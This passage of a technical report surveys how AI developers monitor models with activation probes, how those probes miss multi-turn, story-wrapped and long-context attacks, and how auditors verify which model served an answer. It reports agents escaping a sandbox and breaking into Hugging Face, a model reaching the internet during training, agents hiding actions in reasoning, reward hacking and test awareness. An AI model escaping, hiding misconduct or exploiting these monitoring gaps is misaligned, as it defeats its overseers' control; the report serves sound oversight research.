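An attention probe can give harmful tokens more weight, but in a long enough prompt the ordinary tokens still outweigh them. If each harmful token counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, 100 harmful tokens make up 92% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 1.1% in a prompt of 900,000. Kramár and colleagues' results show that the attention probe raises too few flags on long prompts, although at one point they describe it as raising too many.

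Taking a maximum avoids this dilution but gives every token a chance to trigger a false alarm. Suppose an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A 1,000-token prompt then triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

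The rolling attention probe is a compromise that averages over windows of ten tokens. If a single token is odd, its nine neighbours usually pull the average down, while a real request tends to fill the whole window. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their further experiments.

The mean probe must have missed the long attacks because averaging diluted the signal from the harmful tokens. That signal must still have been detectable in the long context, since the MultiMax and EMA probes were also trained without long prompts and caught at least 98% of the long attacks. The false alarms are harder to explain. Some may come from the larger number of tokens, and others from changes in the activations themselves, since Goodfire's engineers noticed in their work for Rakuten that the norm of activations grows with context length.

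The long attacks used different harmful requests from the short ones, so the two test sets differed in more than length. But the different requests can't explain much of the 99% failure rate, because other probes detected nearly all of the same attacks.

The mean probe failed even though the short and long tests used identical weights. Prompt length is a property of the deployed system, not the substrate, so proving which weights produced a reading (discussed in a later section) would not have revealed this problem.

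### Conversations and jailbreaks

The rolling attention probe worked well on long inputs but less well under other changes. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, compared with 9% of short single-turn attacks, even though its training data included such conversations. An attacker can start with innocent questions and gradually become explicit, so the evidence may be spread over many messages instead of filling one window.

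The EMA probe missed only 5% of these attacks but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, so it had mostly learned to detect the topic.

In another test, Kramár and colleagues applied known jailbreaks to the short attacks. The mean probe missed 70% of the resulting prompts and the rolling attention probe missed 2.4%. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to hide each attack inside a story, and used another model to check that the answers were still harmful. The rolling attention probe missed 42% of these attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier on the same prompts, missed 21%.

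No monitor was best on every test, and one with a low overall error can still miss most attacks of a particular kind. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, but its weighted test error was only 3.53% because the weighting favors a low false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model used as a classifier, missed 55% of the same attacks but had a slightly higher weighted error of 3.71%.

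### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to train on long prompts. The attention probe then missed only 1.34% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. The activations for a set of million-token prompts don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, so the software has to keep moving them in and out.

Changing the probe's design takes less compute than training it on long prompts. AlphaEvolve's final probe, trained without long prompts, had a weighted error of 2.53%, close to the 2.38% of the attention probe trained with them. The differences between the leading designs are too small to show which is best. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their results, the rolling attention probe beat AlphaEvolve's probe 51% of the time.

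They also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation prompts. This typically lowered the weighted error by only 0.3 percentage points, whereas a typical version of the best design had an error 3.9 points lower than a typical mean probe.

Another option is a cascade, in which the operator sets two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one are flagged, and a language model classifies the rest. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though the uncertainty is large.

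A cascade can't correct a wrong probe score that falls outside the thresholds. If a long attack scores −0.999 and the lower threshold is −0.5, the prompt passes without being sent to the language model. The operator would need to send some low-scoring prompts to the language model as well.

### How much the Gemini study shows about deployment

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google deployed. The deployed probes may therefore differ from the ones they tested, and the published error rates were measured on test sets, not in live use. The harmless test prompts are fairly realistic, since many come from user traffic with personal details removed, but the long attacks are artificial. A real million-token session might contain hours of conversation, tool results and an agent's own notes, with a harmful goal that could be spread throughout.

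The main results also concern a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They show how the probes performed when the text changed, but not how a frozen probe would perform after Google fine-tuned or replaced the model. The probes classify only inputs, so they would miss a harmless-looking request that leads to a harmful answer.

Anthropic made different choices in its production system. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), which compares the two systems, Anthropic's probes use every layer and examine the user's message together with the model's answer. They are meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they held up well when testers tried to defeat them. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the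 user.

A probe that reads the model's answers covers more kinds of misuse, but it is also exposed to the differences in generated text that changed many verdicts in Khatri's experiments.

### Probes as the first layer at OpenAI

Google and Anthropic use probes to look for misuse by customers. OpenAI also uses them to look for misconduct by its own models, such as deception or unauthorized actions. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was combining activation classifiers with automated investigators. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, describes activation probes as "Layer 0" of a larger system.

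NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes how the layers work together. The probes screen activity using little compute and flag as many possible problems as they can, even if some are false alarms. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the agent's record with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person.

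OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment.

The random sample lets OpenAI estimate how many problems the probes miss in current traffic. If the reviewer finds 10 real problems in the sample, the probes have probably missed about 200 in total. Because the estimate doesn't rely on an old test set, it could reveal that a probe had become less accurate after an update or after users began writing much longer prompts. But it leaves out problems that the reviewer also fails to recognize, and it is unreliable for rare events. A single missed incident has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, and even if the probes miss 20 incidents, there is a 36% chance that the sample contains none of them.

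OpenAI's post gives detection times but, as Diario TI points out, no detection rates. The times describe the whole system, so they can't be attributed to the probes.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the tests in which this began. It later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its improved monitoring system and found that the system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, and nobody had published an independent check. The replay tested the system's probes only if OpenAI had stored or recomputed the agents' activations.

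The other time comes from a real event in September, when a model in a training run found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

The probes may have played no part in the September alert. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI skips the probes for its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and for internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, and sends both straight to the language-model reviewer. OpenAI paused its most advanced reinforcement learning after the September escape, which suggests the escape happened in such a run.

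NDTV Profit attributes the exemption to the sensitivity of the probes. Another good reason not to rely on a frozen probe during reinforcement learning is that training keeps changing the weights, which made a probe stale in the coding experiment described in the first section. OpenAI may or may not have had this reason in mind.

OpenAI also tries not to teach its models to evade the monitors. When a training example triggers a monitor, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. Otherwise the model could earn more reward by hiding misconduct than by avoiding it. OpenAI has already seen agents hide their actions this way in their written reasoning. Training could have the same effect on activations if a probe's flags affected the reward.

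### What happens after a flag

A correct reading protects people only if it leads to action. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from running alerts around the clock for all its internal work. Only alerts from its most advanced training runs can wake a member of staff at night. The alerts are switched off for internal Codex traffic.

OpenAI uses a different version of the system to monitor outside customers' tool-using sessions with models above its critical threshold for cybersecurity risk. This version can pause a conversation, but it does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. It covers tool-using requests made through OpenAI's Responses API but not through the older Chat Completions API. The monitors may also have less context if a customer has an agreement that OpenAI will keep no data.

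The same model can therefore run with or without this monitoring, depending on how a customer connects. A regulator checking whether a deployed system is monitored would have to ask about each route to the model as well as the accuracy of the probes.

Outside companies also want to supply monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models reward hack, or cheat to score well on a task. The company built probes that detect this signal and presents them as a way to catch cheating in real time and at scale. A supplier has less control over model updates than a company that monitors its own model, so it has to learn about each change to the weights before it can check whether its probes still work.

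Goodfire has since used probes during training as well. In early tests that Booth describes, models had to solve maths puzzles and were told not to open an available file of answers. Under ordinary training, they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire's method uses a probe to penalize this cheating. So far it has been tried only on models about a three-hundredth the size of the leading ones. A company that trains a model against a probe needs another way to check the result, because the model may have learned to evade the probe instead of to stop cheating.

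### Reading activations before release

Developers also read activations in audits before they release a model. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation in ordinary sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Unlike a probe, it does not need labelled examples or a property chosen in advance.

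The tool consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first model when the reconstruction is close to the original, so its descriptions have to be informative. The finished tools accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

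In one case, Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user's first language as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages.

The descriptions can also contain false details. The tool might claim that a text about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king when it does not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and confirm their conclusions by other methods, as they did with the training data.

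The Russian answer came from an early training checkpoint of Opus 4.6. This doesn't weaken the diagnosis, because faulty data is worth fixing whichever checkpoint reveals it. But the released model had more training and may no longer have had the problem, so the reading can't be assumed to describe it.

Similarly, the phrase "pre-deployment audit" indicates when the audit took place but not which weights were audited. To apply the findings to the released model, a reader needs to know which checkpoint each reading came from and what changed afterwards.

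The tool also depends on a particular checkpoint, because it learns to describe that model's activations. Developers who use it on a later version have to check that it transfers, as they would for a probe. Failure might be hard to notice, since a language model's descriptions can be fluent even when they are wrong.

A model may be in a different internal state during an audit than in deployment, even if the weights are identical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions suggested awareness of being tested more often on evaluation transcripts than on real user traffic, and less often when the test prompts were made more realistic. They can't check directly what the model believed, but this pattern is what we would expect if the model could partly tell tests from real use. A reassuring result on obvious test prompts is therefore weak evidence about how the same model behaves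 with users.

### Evidence that only the operator can produce

All these companies are reporting on their own products and decide which results to publish. Their reports may still be reliable, since some include unfavorable findings. Kramár and colleagues published poor results for several of their own probes, and OpenAI disclosed that its monitors were off when the Hugging Face incident began. But nobody outside Google can repeat the Gemini experiment, because it requires Gemini's activations.

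An operator could make such reports more useful without revealing its model's weights. It could publish the model version and date for each error rate, when it last retrained the probe or reset its threshold, and what share of traffic the probe covers. It could also publish the number of problems found in random samples of unflagged traffic after each update. Outsiders would still have to trust the operator's figures, but they could see whether the operator had checked the probe since the model last changed.

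## Tests of which model produced an output

An operator's error rates for a probe are useful to a customer only if the customer's requests reach the model on which the operator measured them. A model's name doesn't guarantee this, because a provider can advertise one model and answer with another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this model substitution. Providers usually do it to save money, since a quantized copy or a smaller model from the same family needs less hardware. They may also reroute requests when the servers for the advertised model are busy. Substitution is harder to detect when a provider does it for only a fraction of requests.

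The obvious ways to check which model produced an output are unreliable. When Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, the answers gave at most the family and developer, and almost never the right size or number format. A system prompt could also make a model give another model's name. Benchmark scores hardly differ between a model and its 8-bit copy, and a provider that recognizes well-known test questions can send those to the real model. An auditor can't expect identical text either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services with the setting that always takes the most likely token, and the answers never exactly matched those of a local copy. They attribute this to rounding noise and differences between the providers' software.

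Auditors therefore use statistical tests. Some compare only the text that a service returns, and others also compare numbers computed from the model's activations.

### Comparing samples of text

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test compares a sample of the service's answers with a sample from a trusted copy of the advertised model. Cai and colleagues measured the agreement between two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test then computes

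MMD² = (average agreement within the trusted sample) + (average agreement within the service's sample) − 2 × (average agreement between the two samples).

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, while answers from different sources agree at 9. MMD² is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both samples came from the same model, it would be close to 0. The auditor tests whether chance could produce a 6 by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two samples and recalculating MMD².

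The test often misses 8-bit copies. Its power, the probability that it detects a real substitution, stayed below 0.2 on the smaller models that Cai and colleagues tested, even when every answer came from the copy. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, power on larger models fell to about 0.05, the same as the false-alarm rate. Text classifiers trained to distinguish 8-bit copies from the originals were right 48.7% to 51.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

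Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service:

1. The auditor sends an ordinary user's prompt to the service and generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy.
2. Every answer gets a score. At each position, the trusted copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer actually contains.
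3. The auditor records what share of the 100 local answers score lower than the service's answer.
4. After 100 prompts, the auditor tests whether these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to have any rank among the local answers, so the shares are spread evenly. If a different model writes answers with more unlikely tokens, the shares cluster near 1.

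Zhu and colleagues mixed answers from altered copies of a model into a service's output in proportions from 0 to 100% and averaged their test's power across those proportions. Average power was 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three models, but only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit copies, with a false-alarm rate of 0.05. The test was better at detecting fine-tuning, including LoRA adapters trained for one pass over 500 examples.

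Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on two providers' live services, and the test flagged it in at least 96% of trials at each. This shows that the providers' text differed from the local copy's, but not that either provider had substituted another model.

### One model in many honest configurations

An honest provider may choose its own temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, penalize repetition or add a default system prompt. These choices all change the text, and providers usually don't publish them. An auditor who compares the service with a single reference configuration will therefore flag some honest providers, but allowing for every configuration an honest provider might use may mean missing real substitutions.

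Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, measured this conflict in coding agents that run on Qwen3.5-27B. They compared each service's behaviour with that of the default configuration on a standardized scale. Three permitted configurations had median differences of 4.6 to 13.5, but three altered versions of the weights differed by only 1.7 to 3.1. These were an official 4-bit copy, a model with a small edit, and a model modified to stop it refusing requests. A test with a tolerance just wide enough to accept every permitted configuration detected none of the altered versions.

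Collecting more data doesn't help, because a larger sample also makes legitimate differences in configuration easier to detect. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services with the default configuration alone, the rate of false accusations rose from 24% to 37% as the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four. Their method compares the service with each permitted configuration separately, using both its behaviour in coding tasks and its answers to extra test prompts. It accepts the provider's claim only if a single configuration explains all the evidence. The method detected all three altered versions, but the auditor needs a complete list of permitted configurations and a record of how the real model behaves in each.

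Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, take advantage of a difference between honest changes and partial substitution. An honest change tends to affect every answer a little, while partial substitution produces a few answers that are very unusual for the advertised model. Their auditor sends 200 prompts and scores each answer with a trusted copy. The surprisal s of a token is −log of the probability that the copy gives it. With H for the surprisal that the copy expects at that position and σ² for its variance, the answer's score is

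z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²),

where the sums run over the answer's tokens. If the expected total surprisal is 80 with a standard deviation of 8, and the actual total is 108, then z = 3.5.

These probabilities depend on the temperature, which the auditor doesn't know. The auditor therefore tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to 0. This removes most of any shift that affects all the answers. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3.

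To set a limit on the number of such answers, Mei and colleagues ran the advertised model themselves in 16 to 19 honest configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of honest audits don't exceed, and they used the largest as the limit. It was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and answer length.

On 26 live services that Mei and colleagues had classified as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. To measure detection, they replaced 10% of the advertised model's answers with real answers from services that run other models. The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

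| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release (Qwen3.6-27B), outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release (Qwen3.6-27B), developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
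| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The previous release of the same model was the hardest to detect. When it ran on the developer's platform and gave long answers, the detection rate was at most 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. The older tests did worse under the same conditions. When Mei and colleagues calibrated versions of the MMD test and the rank-based test on the same honest configurations, neither test ever detected the previous release of Qwen or the smaller Gemma when that model supplied 10% of the short answers.

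The result depends heavily on which configurations the auditor considers honest. Qwen's developer appears to penalize repeated words on its own service. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of their list of honest configurations, the false-alarm rate for that service rose from 3.5% to 26.9% on short answers. A service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, so a flag doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. The list also includes quantized copies, so the test tolerates quantization by design. It flagged services that run 4-bit copies in at most 1.3% of audits with short answers.

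### Fingerprints made from activations

Tests that use activations need far less data, because activations can differ even when two models choose the same token. An activation fingerprint is a compressed record of activations that the provider sends with an answer. A verifier usually checks it by running the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and comparing the resulting activations with the fingerprint. The verifier can process all the tokens at once, which is several times faster than generating them one by one.

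In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider finds the 128 largest-magnitude values in the last layer's activation once every 32 tokens and encodes their positions and values as a polynomial. These values are suitable because rounding noise mostly affects small ones. Each record takes 258 bytes, while the full activations for 32 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B would take 262 kilobytes. The verifier recomputes the 128 values and compares their exponents, which give each number's rough size, and then their remaining digits. It rejects the record if more than 38 exponents differ or if the digits differ too much on average.

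This method made no errors in Ong and colleagues' main tests. Honest runs on different hardware and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while runs of other models had at least 125. Runs of the right model with an altered system prompt had at least 67, so a verifier could also detect hidden instructions. But the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was narrow, and they expect slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes to be much harder to detect.

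*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Activation-DiFR, which compares activations using a random projection. The provider and the verifier generate the same random matrix P from a shared seed. P has as many columns as the activation has coordinates, but only a few rows. The provider sends a short fingerprint f = Pa, where a is its activation. The verifier computes f̂ = Pâ, where â is the activation from its own rerun, and measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖. Random projections roughly preserve relative distances, so a large difference between the activations usually remains visible in the fingerprints.

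For example, suppose activations have four coordinates and P has two rows, (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). If the trusted rerun gives the activation â = (2, 1, −1, 0), its fingerprint is f̂ = (1, 0).

| What the provider runs | Activation a | Fingerprint f | Distance from f̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model with different rounding | (2.02, 1, −0.98, 0) | (1.02, 0.02) | 0.03 |
| A quantized copy | (2.3, 0.9, −0.8, 0.2) | (1.3, 0.2) | 0.36 |

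With a limit of 0.1, the verifier accepts the first fingerprint and rejects the second.

In practice the verifier averages the distance over several tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B with two unauthorized changes, 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache, which is the store of attention results for earlier tokens. The table gives the AUC at false-positive rates below 1%, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5:

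| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The ordinary AUC for 4-bit weights was 0.991 with a single token, but that figure is less trustworthy because a run that differed only in its random seed, which doesn't affect the activations for a given text, had an AUC of 0.85. This is probably because the honest sample mixed several types of hardware while each suspect run used one. The run with the changed seed scored 0.51 on the stricter measure.

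For Llama-3.1-8B, Activation-DiFR needed a fingerprint of 0.375 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit cache with an AUC of at least 0.9999, half as much as TOPLOC needed. Fingerprints must be larger when the provider and the verifier use different hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on two types of GPU, Activation-DiFR needed 30 bytes per token to reach the same AUC, and TOPLOC needed 54.

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a user check which model a provider ran without rerunning it. The provider feeds the last layer's activations for the prompt, together with a coded version of a secret, into a small network that compresses them to about 4 kilobytes. The user's computer converts this reply into 128 numbers. It also uses the prompt and the secret, which the provider doesn't know, to calculate what those numbers should be. If the two lists are close enough, the user accepts the reply. A trusted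 platform trains the networks used in this test on activations from the advertised model only, so activations from another model should produce the wrong numbers. In a version without the secret, a provider could fake an acceptable reply without running any language model, and this attack succeeded 99.9% of the time.

SVIP wrongly rejected 3.0% to 4.4% of honest replies and wrongly accepted at most 2.4% of replies from smaller models. Combining about 30 queries makes both kinds of error very rare. Each check takes less than a hundredth of a second, and the user doesn't need the model's weights. But the platform has to replace each secret after a few hundred queries and retrain the networks after about 200,000 secrets. Sun and colleagues only tested replacing models of 13 to 70 billion parameters with models of at most about 7 billion, so these error rates don't apply to a quantized or fine-tuned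 copy of the advertised model.

### A matching replay does not show who wrote the text

A matching fingerprint shows that the advertised model could have produced these activations while processing this text, but not that it generated the text. A provider could write the answer with a cheap model, run the advertised model over it once, and send a valid fingerprint. This would still save money, since processing a finished text costs less than generating it. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this, and Karvonen and colleagues describe it as a general limit of activation fingerprints. SVIP has an even larger gap because it uses only the activations for the prompt, so the provider could write the answer with any model. As with surrogates, this matters only if a probe's reading is used to support a claim about the model that wrote the text.

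Karvonen and colleagues' other test, Token-DiFR, ties the text more closely to the model. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, and the software derives the randomness from a seed. A verifier who knows the seed can recompute which token the advertised model would have chosen at each position. In most runs with an honest provider, over 98% of the tokens matched. Where the tokens differ, the test measures how far the actual token's score falls below the expected token's score. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens, whereas Activation-DiFR needed two. To pass with text from a cheaper model, a provider would have to run the advertised model anyway to find out which tokens it would choose.

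Token-DiFR requires the provider to accept a seed and disclose how it samples tokens. Without a shared seed, a customer can ask the service to take the most likely token every time and check those answers. A dishonest provider could then use the real model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

All the replay tests need the model's weights, so outsiders checking a closed model need other evidence, such as a cryptographic commitment or an attestation signed by hardware.

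### Why identity tests and probes can disagree

None of these identity studies tested a safety probe, so any comparison with the transfer experiments is an inference from separate results. That comparison suggests that an identity test can be too strict or too lenient as a check on whether a probe still works.

Activation fingerprints can reject a model on which a probe still works. Activation-DiFR detects 4-bit weights within a few tokens, but quantization rarely harmed the frozen probes in Duan's benchmark. In the four-coordinate example, a probe with w = (0, 2, 1, 0) scores 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 on the trusted model and 2 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1 on the quantized copy. The verifier would reject the copy even though the probe's score is the same. TOPLOC and SVIP use the last layer, so an update that changes only the layers after the one a probe reads can also alter their fingerprints without affecting the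 probe's reading of the same text.

Text tests can be too lenient. The clearest case is a rotation of the residual stream, which can ruin a frozen probe but which no text test can detect. An activation fingerprint would reveal it immediately. Ordinary updates can also pass a text test. In one setting, API-TAIL almost never detected Qwen's previous release, and the wide tolerance that Lu and colleagues tried accepted a model modified to stop it refusing. Neither study ran probes on these models. But LoRA fine-tuning often harmed the probes in Duan's benchmark, so it's quite possible that a frozen probe would be stale on an update that a tolerant text test accepts.

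There is little evidence on how well activation fingerprints detect fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues tested changes in arithmetic and sampling but no fine-tuned models. Zhu and colleagues' text-based test detected small LoRA adapters, but only with the same decoding settings on both sides.

An auditor who cares about one probe could add w to P as an extra row. The rerun would then show whether the served model's score on that probe matches the trusted copy's, within the tolerance the probe's threshold allows. The quantized copy in the example would pass this check. Most harmless prompts have similar scores, so if the auditor checked only the score, a provider could send a typical value without running the model. The auditor would still need the random rows, with a looser limit, to catch this.

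## Cryptographic and hardware proof of which model was probed

Replay tests need the model's weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret has to give outsiders other evidence. Before an audit, it can publish a cryptographic commitment, which is a code that binds it to one set of weights. It can then prove that the audit result and the deployed system's later answers came from those weights.

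### From an audit to a user's request

Suppose an auditor tests a company's closed chat model, and a hospital later sends it a request. The hospital wants to know that the model answering is the one the auditor tested.

The company first commits to its weights by hashing them together with a long random number and publishing the result. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same code. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a commitment must be hiding, so that it leaks nothing about the weights, and binding, so that the company can't later match it with different weights. A hash made without the random number would also be binding, but anyone could use it to check a guess, such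 as that the company is serving a particular open model.

Next comes the audit. The company can prove the result in two ways:

- Attestation. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, which isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that even the server's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter it. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs that hash with a key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check the signature, but they have to trust the chip's manufacturer.
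- Zero-knowledge proof. The company computes a mathematical proof that a statement is true, without revealing anything else. The statement might be "some set of weights matches this commitment and answers 95% of these questions correctly". This requires no trusted hardware, but far more computation.

When the hospital sends its request, the company uses the same method to show that the committed weights produced the answer. The hospital then compares the commitment with the one in the audit report. Unlike an activation fingerprint, an attestation made while the model generates text also shows that the model produced the answer.

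### Linking an audit to later answers

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that covers this whole sequence:

1. The company and the auditor check the enclave's attestation. The company then sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in encrypted test code and data. Neither can read what the other sent.
2. The enclave runs the tests and signs a record containing the result and the hashes of the model, code and data. This record goes into a public log.
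3. To serve users, a new enclave loads the model and stops if its hash doesn't match the audit record.
4. For each request, this enclave signs a record that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

If an answer reveals a problem that the audit missed, the user can show the signed record to a regulator.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the system with a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's enclaves, which have no GPU. Running the model there cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as running the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU. The paper gives the multiple as 21.7, but that matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave generated fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times.

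The design also lets an auditor test a smaller, quantized copy of the model. An enclave loads the full model, quantizes it, and signs the hashes of both versions. The company serves the full model, and Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of the copy as a valid approximation for both. The signature proves that the copy came from the full model, but not that the audit result applies to the full model. In their tests, the 4-bit copy in the enclave scored 51.4% on MMLU and the 16-bit model scored 58.9%, though the two also ran with different context sizes.

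This approximation is fairly safe for a probe's AUC, since quantization rarely harmed the probes in Duan's benchmark. Quantization's effect on behaviour is less predictable. An audit of one of Masud and Shefa's 4-bit copies would have greatly understated the full model's preference for pandas.

### Signing every model call

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, ran models in enclaves that include a GPU. They designed KNOX for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under official supervision before release. It runs AI agents on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, and signs a record of every model call:

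Sign(H(w, x, y), GPU evidence).

H is a hash function, w is the model's weights, x is the full input, y is the output, and the GPU evidence is the GPU's own attestation. A verifier who knows the hash of the approved weights can therefore detect a substituted model anywhere in the agent.

KNOX hashes the weights only once per run. The enclave also creates its own signing key, which the hardware certifies once. Signing a record with this key takes about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with about 4 milliseconds if the hardware signed each record.

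The agents used models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. KNOX added less than 1% to the running time, and Duddu and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks that put the overhead of the enclave itself below 7%. These overheads are low enough for attestation to be used routinely on models of this size.

The main weakness is physical access. Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by attaching devices to a server's memory, and Duddu and colleagues say that KNOX's guarantees depend on manufacturers adding defences against such attacks. An audit is supposed to protect against a dishonest provider, and a provider that owns its servers has physical access to them.

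### Proving each layer separately

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, divides the proof by layer. For each layer ℓ, the company proves that

h(ℓ) = f(h(ℓ−1); W(ℓ)),

where h(ℓ−1) and h(ℓ) are the activations before and after the layer, W(ℓ) is its weights, and f is its computation. The company publishes commitments to the weights and to the activations at each layer boundary. Each layer's proof has to start from the same committed activations with which the previous one ended, which gives an unbroken chain from the prompt to the output. The verifier never sees the weights or activations.

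This structure suits probes well, because an auditor who cares only about a reading at layer 20 could skip the proofs for later layers. The company would need one extra proof, that the committed activation gives the stated score. This would extend Wang's design, but it should add little computation. A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates needs 4,096 multiplications, while one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 200 million per token.

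Proving the layers takes the most computation. Wang needed 94 seconds on a single processor to prove one complete layer with activations of 128 numbers. At 256 numbers, the computation ran out of memory. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, Wang projects a proving time of about 14 minutes if one GPU proves the layers in turn, or 2 minutes with 12 GPUs.

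The proof also covers a slightly different computation from the one a server normally runs, because NanoZK uses fixed-point numbers and replaces functions such as the exponential with tables of 65,536 values. These substitutions changed perplexity by less than 0.01%, but even small rounding differences can change the text a model writes.

### Checking random paths

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) check a few randomly chosen steps of the inference instead of proving them all. The company must commit to every activation before it learns which ones the verifier will check.

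The company builds a Merkle tree from the activations. It hashes each row, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left, which it publishes. It can later reveal a single row, along with a few of the intermediate hashes, to prove that the row was in the tree from the start.

The check then goes backwards through the model. The verifier picks a random output value, then one of the values that fed into it, and so on until it reaches the input. At each step the company reveals the relevant weights and activations, and the verifier tests whether

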